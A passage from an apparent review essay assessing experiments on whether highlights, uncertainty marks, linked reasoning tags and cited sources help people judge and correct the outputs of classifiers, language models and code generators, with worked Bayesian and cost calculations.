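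Word length mattered again in both groups, and with SHAP its F statistic (4.43) was much closer to that of colour. Real attributions may be harder to read than random ones because they are less evenly spread, which leaves fewer clear differences in shade. Neither study asked people to make a decision. Slightly overrating a long word will seldom change a reviewer's verdict, but a reviewer who dismisses a marked word as irrelevant could miss the reason for an error.

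### Prior beliefs about the model

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. González and colleagues suspected that a similar bias inflates scores in simulation tests when the model is good, because people expect it to give the right answer. They argue that this explains earlier results, including Nguyen's. That seems unlikely in Nguyen's case, because her workers also predicted most of the network's mistakes, and answer leakage is a better explanation.

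Their own experiment used the model with the silly rule, which was right about 15% of the time, and a conventional model, which was right about 75% of the time. The 123 crowd workers read passages and questions and tried to select the words the model would give as its answer, then saw its actual answer. Some saw highlights on the ten highest-scoring tokens, with scores calculated from either plain gradients or integrated gradients. The table shows how often their predictions matched the model's answer, excluding the first 15 questions as practice.

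| Highlights | Silly rule | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 45% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 84% |

Without highlights, people matched the silly model's answer on 16% of questions and gave the correct answer on 48%. They kept expecting sensible answers even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question. Highlights largely overcame this expectation. But the highlights appeared on the questions used to test people and marked the words that had most influenced the model's choice, so people may have inferred the answer from the marked words without working out the rule.

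Integrated gradients did better on the conventional model but worse on the silly one. A researcher who tested only the conventional model would have recommended the method that was worse at revealing odd behaviour.

People's beliefs also persisted when the conventional model went wrong. Some passages included added sentences that distract models but not people. With plain gradient highlights, participants matched the model's answer 49% of the time and the correct answer 60% of the time. With integrated gradients, the figures were 52% and 35%. These participants were more willing to abandon the correct answer, but they still predicted the model's answer only about half the time.

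In another experiment, 48 people compared the highlights of two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one was the silly model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the weaker model was an ordinary one that scored about 20 points lower than the better one, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

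In half of the comments on integrated gradients in that harder comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether those highlights were the more faithful ones. If they were, participants were marking a model down because its true reasons looked strange. People who choose between models this way are partly judging how plausible the highlights are, so they could choose a poor model because its highlights look sensible.

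### Searching for a fault nobody has mentioned

An auditor often has to decide whether a model is safe to use without knowing what might be wrong with it. Among the older experiments, the human study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest to this situation, although it used images. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which were sound and others of which relied on a planted cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the models might rely on such cues and gave the other group no warning.

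Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations. The first was a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image. The second was a set of scores showing how much the model relied on concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. The third was some of the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

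| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, so they were undecided about a model they should have rejected. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective. That is a little harsh, because people who saw only predictions gave the same model a 4, a statistically significant difference. The heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and another result makes no sense, because people who had been warned and saw only predictions preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

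The warning did not make heatmaps more useful. With or without it, people who saw heatmaps rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores can reveal a cue only if someone has listed it as a concept, and an auditor who doesn't know the fault may not think to list it.

Heatmaps have a similar limitation. They can reveal a hospital tag only if the auditor opens an image that contains one and asks about the class linked to the tag. On images without the tag, the heatmaps of the faulty and sound models differed for three of the four methods in the automatic tests, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But an auditor wouldn't normally have a sound copy of the model to compare against, and the difference wouldn't show that the tag was to blame. Heatmaps are therefore better suited to checking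 a suspicion than to forming one, and Adebayo and colleagues recommend using them that way. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can detect unknown cues, but it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a good score doesn't show that an auditor would notice the cue.

Some shortcuts may be easier to spot in text than in images. Anyone who reads the page can see a planted word, and a highlight on "zorp" would stand out more than one on a patch of blurred background. But other shortcuts in text don't correspond to any particular word. If a classifier had learned to treat long hotel reviews as genuine, every word would contribute a little, so the highlights wouldn't single any out.

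## When a highlight can add information

A highlight adds no words to the text, so if it improves a reviewer's decisions, the improvement must have another source. Four premises limit what that source could be.

1. The reviewer already has the text.
2. Software computes the highlight from the text and the model. It can therefore tell an ideal reader something new only about the model, or about the world through what the model has learned.
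3. Real readers have limited attention, so a highlight can also help by directing it.
4. Decisions improve only if the highlight separates right outputs from wrong ones, or brings out evidence that the reader would have missed.

### What an ideal reader could gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. For fake hotel reviews, the decision is whether to flag a review, and a correct choice scores one point. Their ideal reader knows how often each kind of review is fake and always makes the choice with the higher expected score. If half of the reviews are fake, this reader averages 0.5 without reading them (*R*₀) and *R*₁ after reading them. The difference, *R*₁ − *R*₀, is the most that any reviewer could gain from the text.

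Highlights do not raise *R*₁, the best attainable score. The text and the model's answer determine the highlight, so it cannot change the ideal reader's estimate of whether the review is fake.

The same proof implies that the model's answer is also useless to a reader who has everything the model had. Yet Lai and Tan's workers did better when they saw the classifier's answer. The proof therefore shows that highlights can help only people who know less than the ideal reader, who already knows whatever a classifier could learn about fake reviews. Most people don't know which words are more common in fake reviews, and a highlight can pass on some of what the classifier learned from its training examples.

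The proof also assumes that the decision is about the text. Suppose two toxicity classifiers both score a comment at 0.90, one because of an insult and the other because of the name of an ethnic group. The text and the score are identical, so even an ideal reader could tell which classifier produced the score only from the highlight. An auditor looking for bias needs this information.

One of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's demonstrations is of this kind. The task was to decide whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of the patterns most active inside it. The three strongest patterns contained nearly all the useful information. An AI system acting as the reviewer gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three patterns and 4 from five, so it did not use most of that information.

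### How much people gained in two earlier experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed Lai and Tan's data on fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' data on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. The table shows what they call the behavioural value of each explanation, the change in people's accuracy when the explanation was added to the model's answer.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
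|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews: highlights | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake reviews: two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake reviews: random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews: highlights for the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews: highlights for both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews: highlights for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews: highlights for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

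On the fake reviews, people without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, or roughly 10 points. These rounded figures imply that an ideal reader could gain about 50 points. Highlights added another fifth of the possible gain, leaving about three fifths unachieved.

The ceiling is uncertain because it could change if the reviews were grouped differently. Every review is different, so an ideal reader fitted to the data could memorise the right answers. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and checked that the reader did about as well on reviews outside the fitting sample.

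The researchers also estimated how much information an explanation contained that people had not already used. They gave the ideal reader people's decisions instead of the text, then added the explanation and measured the improvement. For the fake reviews, highlights and similar reviews each supplied between 26% and 39% of the information missing from people's decisions.

For sentiment, the explanations supplied almost no useful information, except for the highlights for the AI's answer on book reviews, which on their own contained about half of the useful information in the text. But people can tell that "I gave up after fifty pages" is a complaint without highlighting, so their decisions already reflected most of what the highlights conveyed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that a small pilot without explanations would have revealed this before the main study.

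That advice is sensible, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. They say themselves that an explanation with little new information can still help people extract more from the text. An estimate based on the explanation alone can't rule that out.

The 10-point gain on fake reviews may also overstate how much information the highlights added, because behavioural value includes accuracy people gain by deferring to the AI. Random highlights produced 7 of the 10 points.

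### Directing attention to what people missed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of reader who could benefit from a highlight without learning anything new from it. One misses detail in the text, as someone skimming does, and a highlight can supply it with little effort. The other understands the text but chooses carelessly, and can use the highlight to judge how much to trust the model's answer. A reader who has no idea how the words relate to the truth, or how reliable the model is, would have no basis for judging the highlight.

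*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests highlighting information that the AI has used and people have not. Ordinary attribution methods don't account for what people have already used, so they can mark words that no reader would overlook.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested the idea on house prices with 421 participants. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six facts, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales. People could see these numbers but had little idea how to use them.

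One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were off by about 14% on average. One group of participants saw only the prediction, a second also saw a SHAP value in dollars for each fact, and a third saw the SHAP values with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. The researchers had chosen these facts by collecting unaided guesses from other people and estimating how much each fact's contribution to the prediction could improve those guesses.

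With the AI that used all six facts, people's average error fell by 6.94 percentage points from their first guesses when they saw highlights, compared with 5.88 points with SHAP values alone and 5.96 with no explanation. With the other AI, error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the same kind of highlight, below that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays. Highlighting thus helped when the AI had information that people lacked, and may have done harm otherwise.

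The benefit was about one percentage point, in a task where the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge. Designers of text highlights would first have to find such gaps by collecting unaided judgements. The translation highlights tested by Briakou and colleagues may have worked for a similar reason, since they helped most with reversed meanings that readers tended to miss.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

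Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The odds of error are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the reviewer has seen a highlight:

new odds = old odds × (how often wrong outputs have such a highlight ÷ how often correct outputs do).

If highlights look convincing on 90% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1. A reviewer who put the odds of error at 1 to 4 before seeing a convincing highlight should keep them there afterward, even though the highlight may make the reviewer feel surer.

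Now suppose highlights look strange on 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. A strange highlight then triples the odds that the output is wrong, from 1:4 to 3:4.

| Highlight | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Looks convincing | 80 | 640 | 11% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

This highlight would be useful, but an output with an odd highlight is still more likely to be correct than wrong. A reviewer who rejected all 280 of those outputs and accepted the rest would be right 76% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who accepted everything. Checking the 280 carefully would be better. If the checks were perfect, the reviewer would find 60% of the errors by examining 28% of the outputs.

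The ratio must also hold among outputs that otherwise look alike to the reviewer. If odd highlights appear mainly when the model's reported confidence is low, a reviewer who can see that confidence may learn nothing more from the highlights.

The ratio was probably close to 1 for Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps, which usually marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

Written justifications can have the same weakness. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw its justification. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the justifications may have had no effect, but there is no sign that they helped.

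Zhu and colleagues used AI raters to study what makes errors detectable. On school arithmetic, they looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted without a justification. When the raters were shown justifications from a model early in its training, they caught 72% of these errors, but they caught only 60% after the model was trained further on human preferences. The researchers suspect that this further training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, and so more convincing. In Bayesian terms, that would have moved the ratio towards 1.

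Information from outside the justification helped raters. For mathematics, the software compared the answer with other answers from the same model and pointed out disagreements, which raised scores on the arithmetic problems by 3 to 8 points on a scale where 50 is chance. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 3 to 9 points. Simpler wording did not reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems it lowered scores by 6 to 8 points.

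The AI raters are an imperfect substitute for people, who get tired and may value simpler wording more. The results still fit the argument well, because highlighting a claim that a separate check found doubtful gives the reader evidence about the claim. A highlight computed only from the model that wrote the claim may repeat that model's mistake.

### Whether people can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Here, "help" means complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

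Two of their examples use the same style of highlight. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, and the highlight marks the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, so readers can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Readers have to read the rest of the review to tell whether the answer is right, and by then they no longer need the highlight.

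Fok and Weld give two reasons why checking the AI's reasons so rarely exposes its mistakes. The AI can be wrong for a reason that seems sensible, as in the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a reader who distrusts the highlight may reject a correct answer. In the table above, these cases are the 80 wrong outputs with convincing highlights and the 160 correct outputs with odd highlights.

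Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence alone. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. There are also only five positive cases, and none used highlights based on word-importance scores.

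Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can be useful without revealing whether the answer is right. For example, telling people that a model is often unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it may prompt them to use their own knowledge. The Bayesian example supports this objection, because an odd highlight can be worth acting on without being conclusive. Their own reanalysis supports it less strongly, because the gains on fake reviews did not amount to complementary performance.

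Fok and Weld accept that verification can be partial. They expect that a highlight showing 90% of the route through a maze would still help someone check that a way out exists. With that allowance, their claim is a good guide to which tasks suit highlights, though it is too strict as a rule. They also limit the claim to single decisions, where they think faithfulness matters little. A highlighted sentence that proves the answer is useful even if the model never relied on it, but it would be useless for finding out why the model behaves as it does.

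### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Their five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time and highlighted a path as its explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

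In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, over-reliance was higher on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on either size, but it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy on the largest mazes, where finding the exit without help was hard work.

The second experiment gave the same paths in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. On the medium and large mazes, people over-relied on the AI more than they did with highlighted paths, and about as much as they did with no explanation.

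The researchers then made the errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw three wrong answers, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. In another experiment, people relied on wrong answers less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up more when the maze was medium rather than small, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

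This account may explain some of the failures with text. A toxic comment takes about ten seconds to judge, so highlights can't save much time. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task was also too easy for explanations to reduce over-reliance.

The maze highlights made the AI's answers easier to check, but they also showed the whole route. A wrong answer always had a visible fault, so anyone who followed the path to the end could tell whether the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights marking influential words give much less complete information, and that their results may not extend to such highlights. Helping people find an inconclusive clue faster would save them effort without exposing more errors.

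Highlights may be conclusive for only some answers. In a maze, a valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Similarly, a highlighted clause can confirm in seconds that a contract limits the supplier's liability, but if the AI's answer is that the contract has no such limit, there is no clause to highlight and the lawyer has to search the whole document.

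## Highlights on language-model answers and code

Highlights for a classifier have to mark its input, because its output is only a label. With a language model, software can highlight the output too, because it is text. Suppose someone asks how much paint a wall needs, and the model's answer contains the phrase "40 square metres". Software might highlight that phrase for three different reasons.

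| Type of highlight | What the colour claims about "40 square metres" |
|---|---|
| Link to the question | The phrase refers to a fact the user supplied |
| Model's uncertainty | The model gave these words a low probability |
| Likely correction | A person will probably need to change these words |

None of these is a feature attribution. A link suggests that the phrase has support, while the other two suggest that it may be wrong.

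### Links from the answer to the question

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompt that makes a language model link its answer to facts in the question. A chain of thought is the step-by-step solution a model writes before its final answer. Following eight worked examples in the prompt, the model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes a solution with matching tags wherever it uses them. Software turns each pair of tags into a pair of coloured passages. The model generates these links as part of its text, and nobody measures whether the linked facts influenced the answer.

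To test whether the links help people, the researchers took 120 tagged solutions, half of them wrong. Some were solutions to arithmetic word problems and others were answers to questions about a passage. The researchers also made a plain version of each solution by deleting the tags and keeping the wording. Each of 63 students judged ten solutions, either all highlighted or all plain. They had two minutes per solution and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

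| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in seconds | 62.38 | 47.26 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Missed-error rate | 27.79% | 45.17% |

Students with highlights took about a quarter less time and accepted more solutions, both correct and wrong. They also seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, accepting correct solutions 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones with highlights, compared with 51 points without them.

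Some of the wrong solutions that students accepted show how links can reassure people without good reason. In one problem, a music festival costs 420, a youth club pays a fifth of that, and the organiser already has 90. The model highlighted the right facts and correctly calculated the club's share as 84, but did not subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246. In another, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A link can confirm that a number came from the question, but both mistakes were in the calculations. A third problem was to count the field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model counted two and missed a third, which it had also failed to highlight. A student who checked only the highlighted facts would have found two goals and accepted the answer.

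Students' accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, partly because each student saw only about five wrong solutions. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 17-point drop for wrong solutions has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 6-point rise for correct ones has a margin of about 12. The drop is probably real, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

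The scoring may also exaggerate both changes. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", which counts as a success on a wrong solution and a failure on a correct one. Students with plain solutions were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Some of the errors they appeared to catch may have been in solutions they had not finished checking.

### When most answers are correct

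Half of the solutions in the experiment were wrong, but models are usually right much more often than that. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct. A reviewer's expected accuracy is then

plain: 78.82*a* + 72.21(1 − *a*)

highlighted: 84.48*a* + 54.83(1 − *a*).

Highlights raised accuracy by 5.66 points on correct answers and lowered it by 17.38 points on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy only when more than about 75% of the model's answers are correct. In the experiment, where 50% were correct, highlights lowered accuracy from about 76% to 70%. The threshold is only as reliable as these two differences. If the gain on correct answers was due to chance, highlights would lower accuracy however good the model was.

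Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to estimate that highlights would raise reviewers' accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of test questions. Part of that gain arises because the new prompt also made the models' answers more accurate. On one set, about the positions of objects, the models were right only 59–72% of the time even with the new prompt, and the formula predicts that highlights would lower reviewers' accuracy for all five models.

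The missed-error rate, by contrast, rises from about 28% to 45% regardless of the model's accuracy. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of 50 | 14 | 23 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 950 | 201 | 147 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Total reviewing time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

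Highlights would save four hours and prevent 54 needless rejections, but let through about nine more errors. Leaving time aside, that is a good bargain only if missing an error is less than about six times as costly as rejecting a correct answer. It might be for practice exercises, but hardly for drug doses. (The calculation assumes that reviewers stay as alert when one answer in twenty is wrong as when half are, which is doubtful.)

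The improvement in the models' answers could in principle make up for the extra missed errors, since reviewers can't miss errors that the model doesn't make. At these missed-error rates, the new prompt would have to eliminate about 38% of the model's errors for reviewers to miss no more than before. On the four sets of arithmetic problems, the average share of wrong answers across five models fell from about 12.5% to 9.8%, a reduction of only about a fifth. However, a developer could have software prompt the model to write the tags and then delete them before anyone reads the answer, as the researchers did to make their plain versions. Reviewers would then get the better answers without the misleading reassurance of the colours, but they would lose the time saving.

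### Marks of the model's uncertainty

A language model computes a probability for each token it might write next. Software can then colour the words given the lowest probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calculates a word's uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converting the average back into a probability and subtracting it from 1. For example, if a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. Words with higher uncertainty are coloured a darker red.

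Such a score measures the model's confidence in its choice of word, not whether the statement is true. Confidence can be low because the model is uncertain about a fact or only because several synonyms would fit. It can also be high when the statement is false.

The researchers compared this display with two coarser ones and with no display. For the reasoning-step display, the model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, then gave a percentage for its uncertainty about each. Participants saw these as a diagram. For the coarsest display, the model gave one percentage for the whole answer, which participants saw as a bar.

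The 192 participants, 48 per condition, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers had screened out people with medical jobs. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
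|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI *more* often. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, the odds of agreement were 1.62 times as high as with no display, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions.

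In the published breakdown, agreement with correct answers rose from 82.0% to 88.1% when uncertain words were marked, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 47.2% to 58.3%. In a second set of estimates in the same paper, the rise on wrong answers is about 6 points instead of 11. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the effect of the marks did not differ significantly between correct and wrong answers. The experiment provides no evidence that the marks helped people detect errors, but it does not show that they made detection worse.

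Oddly, showing doubt increased agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks offer local reassurance. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others described them as "visual noise".

People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps instead checked outside sources less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers think people may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. If so, the model's assessment of its own work replaced outside evidence, and it is a poor substitute when the model is overconfident.

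The displays differed not only in level of detail but also in appearance and in how the software calculated uncertainty, so detail alone may not explain the differences in results. The researchers left the uncertainty estimates uncorrected to reflect what current systems might show, so better estimates could have different effects.

Other experiments found that uncertainty marks reduce over-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered difficult questions, some of them from the LSAT, with help from a language model. Highlighting uncertain tokens had this effect but slowed people down, and it did not make them better overall at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A permanent disclaimer did make them better at this on the LSAT questions, without significantly slowing them down. Participants' confidence tended to rise more when they had made the wrong decision about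 whether to rely on the model than when they had made the right one.

The most favourable result comes from a shopping study, Spatharioti (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, which asked people to research and compare products using a search tool built on a language model. Colour-coded highlights that warned of possibly incorrect information substantially increased how often people spotted errors, and their decisions became more accurate. Comparing products usually depends on a few specific facts, so highlighting one gives the shopper a specific claim to doubt. The medical answers were harder to check, and many participants who tried still failed. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being highly confident, but got only half of the questions right.

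### Marks on code that probably needs changing

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of showing programmers which parts of AI-written code they might need to fix. One highlighted the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and the other highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

The researchers found the second set of tokens by asking programmers to correct code that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had written for three short tasks. Six people corrected each program, and the software highlighted any token that at least four of them had changed. The researchers then set the threshold for low-probability tokens so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text (203 and 205 characters).

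In the main experiment, 30 other programmers from a large technology company each corrected the same three programs, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. They had ten minutes per task and could run unit tests, small automatic checks of whether a program gives the right output.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
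| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting low-probability tokens, and possibly faster than no highlights (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hides part of the benefit, because 44% of participants ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions. Participants also added significantly less code with likely edits highlighted than without highlights. The differences in unit tests passed look large but were not statistically significant (p = 0.145), so the evidence suggests that highlighting likely edits makes editing faster and more targeted, but not that it leads to better code. Low-probability highlights were no better than no highlights on any of these measures.

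Programmers would often have changed the tokens in the second set anyway, so the researchers also looked at the same tokens without highlights. Programmers left 54% of them unchanged without highlights and 35% with them, so the highlighting did make a difference. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 77% without highlights and 74% with them, so programmers evidently didn't edit code just because it was highlighted.

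One task was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's code wrongly added a "0" to the end of every result. Highlights of likely edits marked only that zero. The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return". A model has many reasonable ways to begin the next step of a program or name a variable, so each gets a low probability even when all of them would work.

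The highlights of likely edits came from people who had already corrected the same programs, so they were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had yet corrected, perhaps by learning from how its users had changed earlier suggestions. Those records would contain only the mistakes that users noticed, so the bugs that programmers regularly overlook, and most need help with, would stay unmarked.

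Sarti and colleagues made a similar comparison in translation, testing highlights based on earlier corrections against highlights based on a model's uncertainty. The correction-based highlights marked words that at least two of three professional translators had changed. For the uncertainty highlights, the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off and measured how much each word's probability varied. The correction-based highlights did only modestly better, and even the uncertainty highlights covered most of the serious errors that the researchers had planted. But planted errors may be unusually easy for this method to catch, since a model is likely to assign a low probability to a word it would not have written. Errors that the model itself makes with high confidence are a harder test.

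### Errors in unmarked text

Highlights can't mark code that is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra zero was enough to pass the unit tests, but the program still lacked code for a special case. Three of the nine programmers with highlights of likely edits submitted the program without that code, as did three of the ten with highlights of low-probability code and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that highlights caused the oversight. Among the programmers who missed the special case, those with highlights of likely edits submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 for those with no highlights, which may be a sign of over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where code is probably missing.

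Several of their participants assumed that code without highlighting was correct. The same problem arose with toxic comments, where an unmarked comment seemed to have passed a check. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating uncertainty about individual passages of an answer, warns that readers of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest.

The assumption is most dangerous when software estimates uncertainty by running the same question through the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. Suppose a model gives the year of a treaty as 1648, 1652 and 1659 in three attempts. Because the answers differ, the software can mark the year as uncertain. If the model gives the same wrong year all three times, the software detects no uncertainty and leaves the year unmarked. *SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty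 does not guarantee a correct answer and avoiding designs that make unmarked text look verified. This advice is sensible, but a mild warning about misleading marks had no effect in Kunar and Watson's experiment on X-rays.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually justify their answers, and some also link to web pages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these justifications and links affect over-reliance. The study did not test highlights, but its results suggest what highlights on an answer might usefully mark.

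Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanations were not necessarily faithful. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

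| What came with the answer | Theta correct | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. But people with sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Acceptance was this high partly because the wrong answers to these questions often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

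As with highlighted solutions, the best choice depends on whether the aim is overall accuracy or catching errors. Sources alone gave the lowest missed-error rate, but by the same calculation as before, sources with an explanation give higher overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people opened sources. The sources were also real and generally accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

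People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three of the twelve questions and were not randomly assigned, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference.

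Kim and colleagues propose that software should detect and highlight contradictions. Unlike a link to the question or a low-probability word, a highlighted contradiction would give readers something they could verify without opening a source, because when two statements can't both be true, at least one is false. However, nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so such software would not have marked them.

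## Reviewing written reasoning and agent records

People who check a current AI system can often read more than its answer. Many language models write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before they answer. DeepSeek lets users read the whole trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). A model can also write an explanation after it answers, to justify that answer.

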